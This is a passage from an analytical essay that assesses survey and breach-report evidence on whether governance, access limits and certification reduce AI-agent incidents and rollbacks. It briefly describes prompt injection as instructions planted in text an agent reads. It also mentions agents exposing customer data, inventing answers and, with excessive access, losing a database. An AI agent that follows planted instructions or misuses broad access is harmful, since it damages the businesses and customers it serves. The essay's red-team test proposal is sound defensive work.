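Banks offer a slightly better test. Regulators required them to control their software long before AI agents existed, so their governance isn't just a response to having many agents. Financial services, banking and insurance led the industries in Domino's survey on both governance and speed, which is good evidence that strict controls and rapid deployment can coexist. It doesn't prove that governance helps, because banks also have large technology budgets.

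### Why well-governed companies report more rollbacks

*The AI Production Paradox* (2026), from the business messaging and voice provider Sinch, contains the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that governance benefits organisations. The report draws on a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Among organisations that had deployed AI agents to communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back to an earlier version or arrangement. The figure was 81% among those that described their guardrails as fully mature.

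The two figures understate the difference, because the 74% includes the mature companies. Respondents most often gave exposure of personal or customer data as the cause (31%), followed by invented answers and damage to the brand.

This is compatible with Schellman's finding. Well-governed companies could both deploy and withdraw more agents, since a company can only withdraw agents it has launched. The important question is whether the extra rollbacks mean that their agents fail more often.

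A company rolls an agent back only if something goes wrong and somebody notices:

share that roll back = share with a serious failure × share of those that notice and act

Sinch's figures could mean either that the mature companies fail more often or that they notice more of their failures. Suppose 90% of the mature companies have a serious failure and 90% of those notice it. Then 81% roll back. If 95% of the other companies have a failure but only 75% of those notice it, about 71% roll back. The mature companies would then report more rollbacks despite failing slightly less often. If every company noticed every failure, the same rollback rates would mean that the mature companies fail more often.

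The number of agents a company runs further complicates the comparison. Sinch (*Production is where the real story starts*, 2026) asked companies whether they had *ever* rolled back or shut down an agent because of a governance failure. If each agent has a one-in-three chance of this, a company with three agents has a 70% chance of at least one rollback or shutdown, and a company with four has an 80% chance. One extra agent would therefore be enough to explain the whole difference, even if governance had no effect on failures or detection.

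Sinch prefers the detection explanation and has some indirect evidence for it. Among technical leaders, 77% reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders, so survey results depend on how close respondents are to the system. But this eight-point gap is about as large as the gap between mature companies and the average. If technical staff answered for more of the mature companies, the gap between those companies and the average might reflect who took the survey.

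Sinch also draws conflicting conclusions from the result. In its May press release (Sinch, 2026), chief product officer Daniel Morris argues that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. He also attributes their higher rollback rate to better monitoring and control. If that explanation is right, his first argument fails, because the higher rate is not evidence against governance.

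Morris proposes better communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells. Sinch found a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and respondents' confidence in deployment, the highest among 4,656 pairs of variables. It therefore calls satisfaction the strongest predictor of successful deployment. But Sinch also found that confidence didn't go with fewer failures, since 75% of the confident respondents had experienced a rollback. The correlation mainly shows that respondents who were satisfied with their infrastructure also felt confident about their projects.

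*Control* (2026), from the document-management company Box, provides more direct evidence about detection. In it, 60% of the organisations furthest ahead with AI reported an incident in which an AI tool showed someone content they shouldn't have seen, compared with 46% of those at an early stage. The advanced organisations were also more likely to claim comprehensive visibility of how employees used AI with company content (73%, compared with 17% of early-stage organisations).

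A further 28% of the early-stage respondents said that they were unaware of any incident or had never looked for one. Leaving out those respondents raises the early-stage rate from 46% to 64%, slightly above the advanced organisations' 60%. This adjustment is crude, because some of the 28% must really have had no incident and the advanced group may include a few who never looked. Still, it shows that advanced organisations could easily be reporting more minor incidents because they are more likely to look for them.

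Differences in detection explain less of the gap in serious incidents, which are harder to miss. Significant incidents affected 32% of the advanced organisations and 17% of the early-stage ones, and the same adjustment raises the lower figure only to 24%. Box acknowledges that the gap also arises because advanced organisations run more agents and connect them to more systems. They probably suffer more real incidents in total, though perhaps fewer per agent.

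Box compares this with aviation, where it says the safest fleets keep the fullest incident records. The comparison is useful, but investigators count plane crashes independently, so anyone can check whether airlines that report more problems have fewer crashes. Nobody keeps such a count for AI agents. Survey estimates of how common incidents are also vary widely. About 8% of organisations reported AI-related incidents to McKinsey, while 49% told Box about a data exposure.

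Even a real rise in rollbacks isn't always bad. If the refund agent starts overpaying customers and the shop withdraws it after five minutes, the rollback shows that monitoring worked. A shop that never notices the same fault, even after it runs all night, reports no rollback. Sinch's question also doesn't distinguish an hour's pause from a permanent closure. To tell good rollbacks from bad ones, a company would have to record how much harm the agent did before the rollback, how long it stayed off and whether it came back.

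Better detection and larger numbers of agents are more likely explanations than governance making agents worse. The rollback figures don't show that mature governance prevents failures either.

### Projects that governance slows down

Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports on a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In the survey, 96% of respondents said that governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI initiative. Agents and automated workflows were affected most often. According to EconoTimes, the respondents were 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million, who answered in June and July 2026 about the previous year.

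The 96% doesn't prove that governance slows deployment, because a company can answer yes if governance complicated just one of its projects. If a company has 20 AI projects and governance has an independent 15% chance of complicating each, the chance that it complicates at least one is 96%. The figure also doesn't show how long the delays were, or distinguish a useful delay, such as one that stops an agent with an administrator's key from going live, from three weeks spent waiting for a signature.

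Zapier's *The future of AI governance in 2026* has a similar result with the same weakness. Zapier, which sells software for automating work, surveyed 200 people, and 93% said that governance constraints at least occasionally kept AI initiatives out of production, though "occasionally" could mean one project in fifty.

In Box's survey, 76% of respondents said that their current governance requirements were slowing the deployment of agents, while 93% agreed that *better* governance would help them move faster over time. The 76% deserves more weight because it describes what respondents thought was happening. Few people would disagree with the second statement, whatever their experience, because it assumes an improvement.

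These complaints are compatible with the surveys that link governance to more deployment. Schellman and Domino compared different companies, while OneTrust, Zapier and Box asked about projects within a company. A large, capable company may have both more agents and more delays than a small one. As with the favourable surveys, the sponsors of the delay surveys benefit from the results. OneTrust sells to companies that want faster governance, so a finding that slow governance holds back projects helps it sell its products.

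Slow approval can also push employees towards unapproved AI tools, which the delay figures don't measure. A third of OneTrust's respondents said that employees had used such tools because approved ones weren't available quickly enough. If the shop takes six weeks to approve an agent, a clerk may start pasting customers' complaints into her own AI account, where the shop keeps no logs and sets no limits. EY's finding that 47% of organisations had bypassed their own process is consistent with this. A strict policy can therefore lead to more ungoverned AI, and the company will still count as well governed in a survey that covers only whether a policy exists.

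### How written rules could speed deployment

Governance would most plausibly increase deployment by reducing the number of decisions that people have to review. State of AI reports that, among companies in Schellman's survey with agents in testing or production, 32% require a person to review every agent action, while only 22% have set thresholds that trigger a review.

Suppose the refund agent prepares 500 refunds a day and a clerk spends two minutes checking each. That is nearly 17 hours of work, so the shop needs at least two clerks and has saved very little. If the shop requires approval only above £250, and 5% of refunds exceed that, the clerk reviews 25 refunds in 50 minutes. The clerk then has time to review more, so the shop can give the agent more tickets.

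Schellman's report describes a fuller version, with risk tiers much like Podala Narasimha's. It adds a tier for medium-risk work, which goes ahead immediately, but someone reviews it within 24 hours and can reverse it. The company saves time on this work as well as on the low-risk work that runs unattended.

OneTrust's respondents reported causes of delay that fit this explanation. They mentioned unclear ownership and manual or inconsistent reviews, as well as problems with data, privacy and security. A named owner and written thresholds would address the first two, and neither requires expensive software.

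The evidence for this mechanism is still mostly arithmetic and common sense, because the surveys asked about governance as a whole and not about particular rules. A company with many teams could test it fairly cheaply by introducing written thresholds in a randomly chosen half of its teams, and in the other half six months later. At the end of those six months, it could compare how many agents each half had working and how much their mistakes had cost. Random assignment would make the two halves about equal in size, money and quality of management, so these factors would be unlikely to explain a difference in results.

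## Do the practices reduce breaches and failures?

IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that, among organisations that had a security incident involving an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). This is weak evidence that controls prevent incidents unless we know how many organisations without incidents also lacked them. If the share was about the same in both groups, the figure would not suggest that controls help.

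### The missing base rate

The research firm Ponemon Institute interviewed staff for the study at 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the 602 organisations, 21% reported an AI incident and 40% applied access controls to AI models and data.

Those percentages imply roughly the following numbers of organisations:

| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total |
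| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

The risk in each group is then:

without controls: 0.21 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 32%

with controls: 0.21 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 4%

On these figures, breached organisations without access controls were nearly eight times as likely to have had an AI incident as those with them. That is a better argument for controls than the 92%, but it depends on only about ten organisations that had an incident despite having controls. If there had been 20, the ratio would fall to about 3.5.

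### Why the eightfold gap is unreliable

The calculation assumes that "controls" meant the same thing in both questions, which may not be true. The 92% lacked *proper* controls, which the study says include role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication. The 40% applied access controls of some kind. A company with one shared password on its AI system might fall into both groups.

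If so, fewer than 40% of organisations had proper controls, and the result changes a great deal:

| Share of all 602 with proper controls | Risk without them | Risk with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 32% | 4% |
| 20% | 24% | 8% |
| 8% | 21% | 21% |

In the last row, proper controls make no difference. Wording affects the figures in these studies. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) reports in one place that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policies, and in another that 87% have no "governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk".

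Hindsight probably adds to the gap. A company that has just had a breach through its AI system will look for a missing control and usually find one, while a company with the same weak permissions and no incident may still think its permissions are fine.

Another problem is that the sample includes only breached organisations. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 companies without controls have an AI breach and 100 have another kind, and that controls halve both risks, so the figures for 1,000 companies with controls are 20 and 50. AI breaches make up 29% of the total in both groups, so a study of breached companies would find no benefit, even though the controls prevented 70 breaches. The error can also go the other way. If controls do nothing, but the companies that have them are large and suffer 600 ordinary breaches alongside their 40 AI breaches, the AI share drops to 6% and the controls appear to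 be very effective.

Careful companies also differ from careless ones in many ways besides access controls. IBM's 2025 report on breach costs lists 21 factors associated with cheaper breaches, including identity and access management, with a saving of $189,838, and "quantum security tools", with a saving of $196,951. Those tools protect data against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. No attacker is known to have had such a computer, so the tools can hardly have made the breaches much cheaper. More likely, companies that buy them spend heavily on security in general, and the same may be true of companies with good access management.

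The 21 savings add up to about $3.8 million, or 85% of the average cost of a breach that year. A company that adopts all 21 practices should not expect to save that much, because largely the same well-run companies use them. In 2026 the saving associated with identity and access management was $225,622, less than 5% of the average cost of a breach.

IBM acknowledged in 2025 that its sample wasn't statistical, that it probably favoured organisations with mature security programmes, and that variables it left out might explain the results. IBM also has a commercial interest, because it sells products for managing agents' identities and advertises them next to the findings on the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The study is compatible with access controls preventing most AI incidents or very few.

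Comparing one year with the next also gives little evidence of whether access controls prevent AI incidents. In IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), 13% of breached organisations had an AI incident, and 97% of those with an incident lacked proper access controls. A year later, the shares were 21% and 92%. These changes are hard to interpret because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year and many companies were adding AI systems in the meantime.

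### Counting agent incidents

Surveys about AI agents report more incidents than IBM's study, but their results differ from one another. Token Security paid for and helped write the survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Zenity (2026) commissioned another Cloud Security Alliance survey, published the same month. Both sponsors sell security for agents. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) covered AI in companies' computing infrastructure more broadly, and Teleport sells access controls for that infrastructure.

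| Survey | Who answered | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 65% had an agent incident in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 47% had an agent incident in the past year |
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders | 35% had a confirmed AI incident, and 24% suspected one |

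The first two differ by 18 percentage points. Samples of that size would almost never produce such a gap by chance, so either the questions or the respondents must have differed. The figures also look high beside the official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) from DSIT and the Home Office, in which 43% of UK businesses had identified any cyber breach or attack. Agents are unlikely to cause more trouble than all cyberattacks combined. The official survey covers businesses in general, including many that don't use agents, while the security firms surveyed specialists and may have counted an agent's own mistakes as incidents.

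Many respondents may also be guessing. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. If the refund agent uses the manager's password, the shop can't tell whether the agent or the manager issued a bad refund. Giving the agent its own identity might therefore raise the number of agent incidents the shop reports, even if the number of bad refunds falls.

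### Privilege and incidents in Teleport's survey

Teleport also compared organisations by how much access their AI systems had, which makes its survey more relevant to least privilege than the others. Of the organisations whose AI had more access than it needed, 76% had a confirmed or suspected incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI had only the access appropriate to its task. Teleport concludes that organisations with properly limited access have "4.5x fewer incidents". However, the percentages show that these organisations were 4.5 times less likely to report any incident, not that they had 4.5 times fewer, since one organisation may have had many.

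Teleport doesn't publish the size of each group, but 70% of respondents said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would have. If those respondents are the over-privileged group, the other group has about 60 organisations, about ten of which had an incident. That is a small group, but a gap of 59 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

Industry alone can't explain the gap. Incident rates ranged from 84% in financial services to 36% in the industry with the lowest rate. If industry mattered and access didn't, any mix of companies should have a rate of at least about 36%, well above the 17% that Teleport found. Companies' confidence in their AI can't explain the gap alone either, because even the less confident organisations had a rate of 33%.

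Hindsight is harder to rule out. Respondents judged their AI's access after any incident had happened, and an incident can make that access look excessive. PocketOS's founder would have described his agent's access differently before he lost the database. Organisations that give AI more access may also give it harder and riskier jobs. Matching a person's access is also a low standard for least privilege, since many employees have more access than they need.

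Teleport's result is still the best of this survey evidence because the gap is large and easy to explain, since an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. The true effect is probably smaller than 4.5-fold. Asking companies about their agents' permissions now and about incidents a year later would remove most of the hindsight bias.

### Confidence is not a measurement

In Teleport's survey, 72% of companies that were confident in their AI deployment had a confirmed or suspected incident, compared with 33% of the rest. As with Sinch's rollback figures, the reason may be that the confident companies run more AI. But the result does mean that companies still need to check their deployments when managers are confident in them.

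Similarly, in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see all their AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of respondents (68 + 82 − 100 = 50%) must therefore have been highly confident despite having discovered unknown agents. Some of them may have had good reason, if they had found the agents with a new tool that they now trusted. But 41% of all respondents had discovered unknown agents more than once.

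Confidence also depends on the question. Most of Schellman's respondents thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time-to-Trust Phase as They Build AI Autonomy Foundations* (2026), 84% of respondents doubted they could pass one focused on agents' behaviour or access. The two surveys had different respondents, but specific questions may well make people think of specific gaps.

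Software can measure permissions directly, without relying on people's opinions of their own work. The security firm Tenable (2026) analysed cloud systems and found that 18% of organisations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. A role is a set of permissions that a program can borrow. The 18% doesn't contradict Teleport's 70%, because Tenable looked at one kind of role on one company's cloud, while Teleport asked about AI systems of every kind. Showing that limited permissions prevent harm would require combining scans like these with records of later incidents.

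### What Cyber Essentials shows

Older security schemes have had more time to produce results. The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, protection against malicious software, and limits on who can access what. For the ordinary certificate, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire, and for Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. In the year to June 2025, certification bodies issued 38,591 ordinary certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates, according to the UK government.

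The main evidence for Cyber Essentials is the NCSC's report that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance than those without a certificate. This figure is unrelated to IBM's 92%. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister cited it and said "we can now prove that it does" improve security.

The comparison is less clear than it sounds because the data come from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. Businesses that buy cyber insurance separately may do so because they expect to need it, and they will remember that they have a policy. Those that get it free with a certificate may forget about it or decide that a small loss isn't worth the paperwork, which would reduce claims without preventing any attacks.

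Self-selection is also severe, because companies that volunteer for a security check are unlikely to be typical of the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024. A UK government press release in 2026 worded the insurance figure misleadingly, saying that "92% fewer insurance claims were made by organisations with Cyber Essentials" and that this proved the scheme worked. Read literally, that compares numbers of claims, and a group that makes up 0.6% of organisations would make over 99% fewer claims than the rest even if certification did nothing. The NCSC's version makes sense because it compares the chance of a claim.

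Even so, a gap of 92% is hard to explain by selection alone. That would require certified companies to have been about one-twelfth as likely to claim as other companies before they did anything to get the certificate. If they were already a third as likely, certification would still have cut their claims by 76%. Certification therefore probably reduces claims, although nobody can tell by how much without knowing more about the uncertified companies.

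The official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), does not settle the question. It concluded that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that also use other standards, according to the summary on the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page. But its figure for the reduction in insurance claims was 80%, not 92%, and came from the NCSC, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). An 80% reduction leaves certified companies with 20% of the usual risk, two and a half times the 8% left by a 92% reduction. The evaluation also collected opinions, and 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. CyberSmart, which sells certification, presents this as good news, but people who have paid for a certificate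 are likely to think well of it.

A better test would use companies that were required to certify rather than those that chose to. The minister said that organisations that require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials experience fewer incidents involving those suppliers. Several large UK banks have agreed with the NCSC to promote the scheme among suppliers. If a bank required it of all its existing suppliers on a fixed date, researchers could compare the number of incidents before and after. They could account for changes in the number of attacks by making the same comparison at a bank that had no such requirement. The comparison would fail if the first bank dropped its weakest suppliers at the same time.

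### The harder case of ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the older counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001 for information security, so evidence about it would be the nearest guide to whether an AI management certificate prevents harm. Its effect is harder to evaluate than that of Cyber Essentials because each company chooses its controls according to its own risks. Two certified companies may protect their systems very differently, so the average effect of certification is a poor estimate of its effect at either one.

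Counting incidents before and after certification could also give the wrong answer. The standard requires companies to manage and record security incidents, so a newly certified company may report more of them while suffering fewer. Researchers would do better to count breaches that outsiders can see, such as stolen data offered for sale, and to compare newly certified companies with similar ones that will be certified a year later. Both groups have chosen to seek a certificate, which removes much of the self-selection. Profits and share prices would be poor measures of security, because a certificate can win customers without preventing attacks.

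### Whether the older results carry over to agents

Even if Cyber Essentials prevents most common attacks on ordinary companies, the shop could expect a similar benefit from securing its refund agent only if several other things were also true.

For results from older software to apply to agents, agents would have to fail for the same reasons, and to a large extent they do. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). Secure settings and limits on access address both. These shared causes are the strongest reason to expect the older results to apply.

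Most of the controls don't work against attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. A shop's firewall lets a customer's ticket through because the shop wants to read tickets, and a software update doesn't stop a model from following instructions planted in one. In 2025, IBM found that prompt injection featured in 17% of AI incidents. Limits on access still help because they reduce what an agent can do when it follows planted instructions.

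For the insurance results to apply to agents, harm would have to come mainly from outsiders. Cyber Essentials protects against attackers, and its insurance data count claims for cyber incidents. If the shop's agent misreads the returns policy and overpays honest customers, nobody has attacked it, and the shop's insurer might not cover the loss. Cyber claims therefore provide very little evidence about agents' own mistakes. To limit those mistakes, the shop needs refund limits, delays and alarms, which Cyber Essentials doesn't test.

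Finally, the controls would have to stay in place between checks. A company renews Cyber Essentials once a year, which suits laptops and staff accounts better than agents that an employee can set up in an afternoon. An agent created in March with an old administrator key may do damage long before the next assessment in December. Only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security had a formal process for retiring agents. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations secured the accounts and keys that programs use in AI workflows.

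Access limits and secure configuration probably also reduce incidents involving AI agents, but the older results can't be used to estimate by how much. The Cyber Essentials results therefore don't support a supplier's promise of 92% fewer agent incidents.

### What a convincing test would need

Serious breaches are rare, so a direct test needs many companies. Suppose 4% of companies with agents suffer a serious agent breach each year, and narrow permissions halve that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 1,140 companies with narrow permissions and another 1,140 without them for a year. That is more companies than IBM and Teleport studied combined.

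Insurers are better placed than most to do this. They have thousands of customers, ask about security before they issue a policy, and learn about losses when customers claim. If an insurer asked whether each agent had its own identity and what its keys allowed it to do, it would have the answers before any incident, so hindsight couldn't distort them. Customers would also have a reason to answer truthfully, since an insurer may refuse to pay if they don't. Insurers would still have to adjust for each customer's size and number of agents, and they would miss losses too small to claim for.

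The shop can test its own controls without waiting for such a study. It could write 300 fraudulent tickets and run them through a copy of its system that pays out no real money, first with the old shared key and then with the single-order token, and count the wrong refunds each time. If none of the 300 produces a wrong refund with the token, the true rate for tickets like those is probably below 1%. A determined fraudster will write better tickets than the shop's staff, so somebody who knows how the agent works should write some of them.
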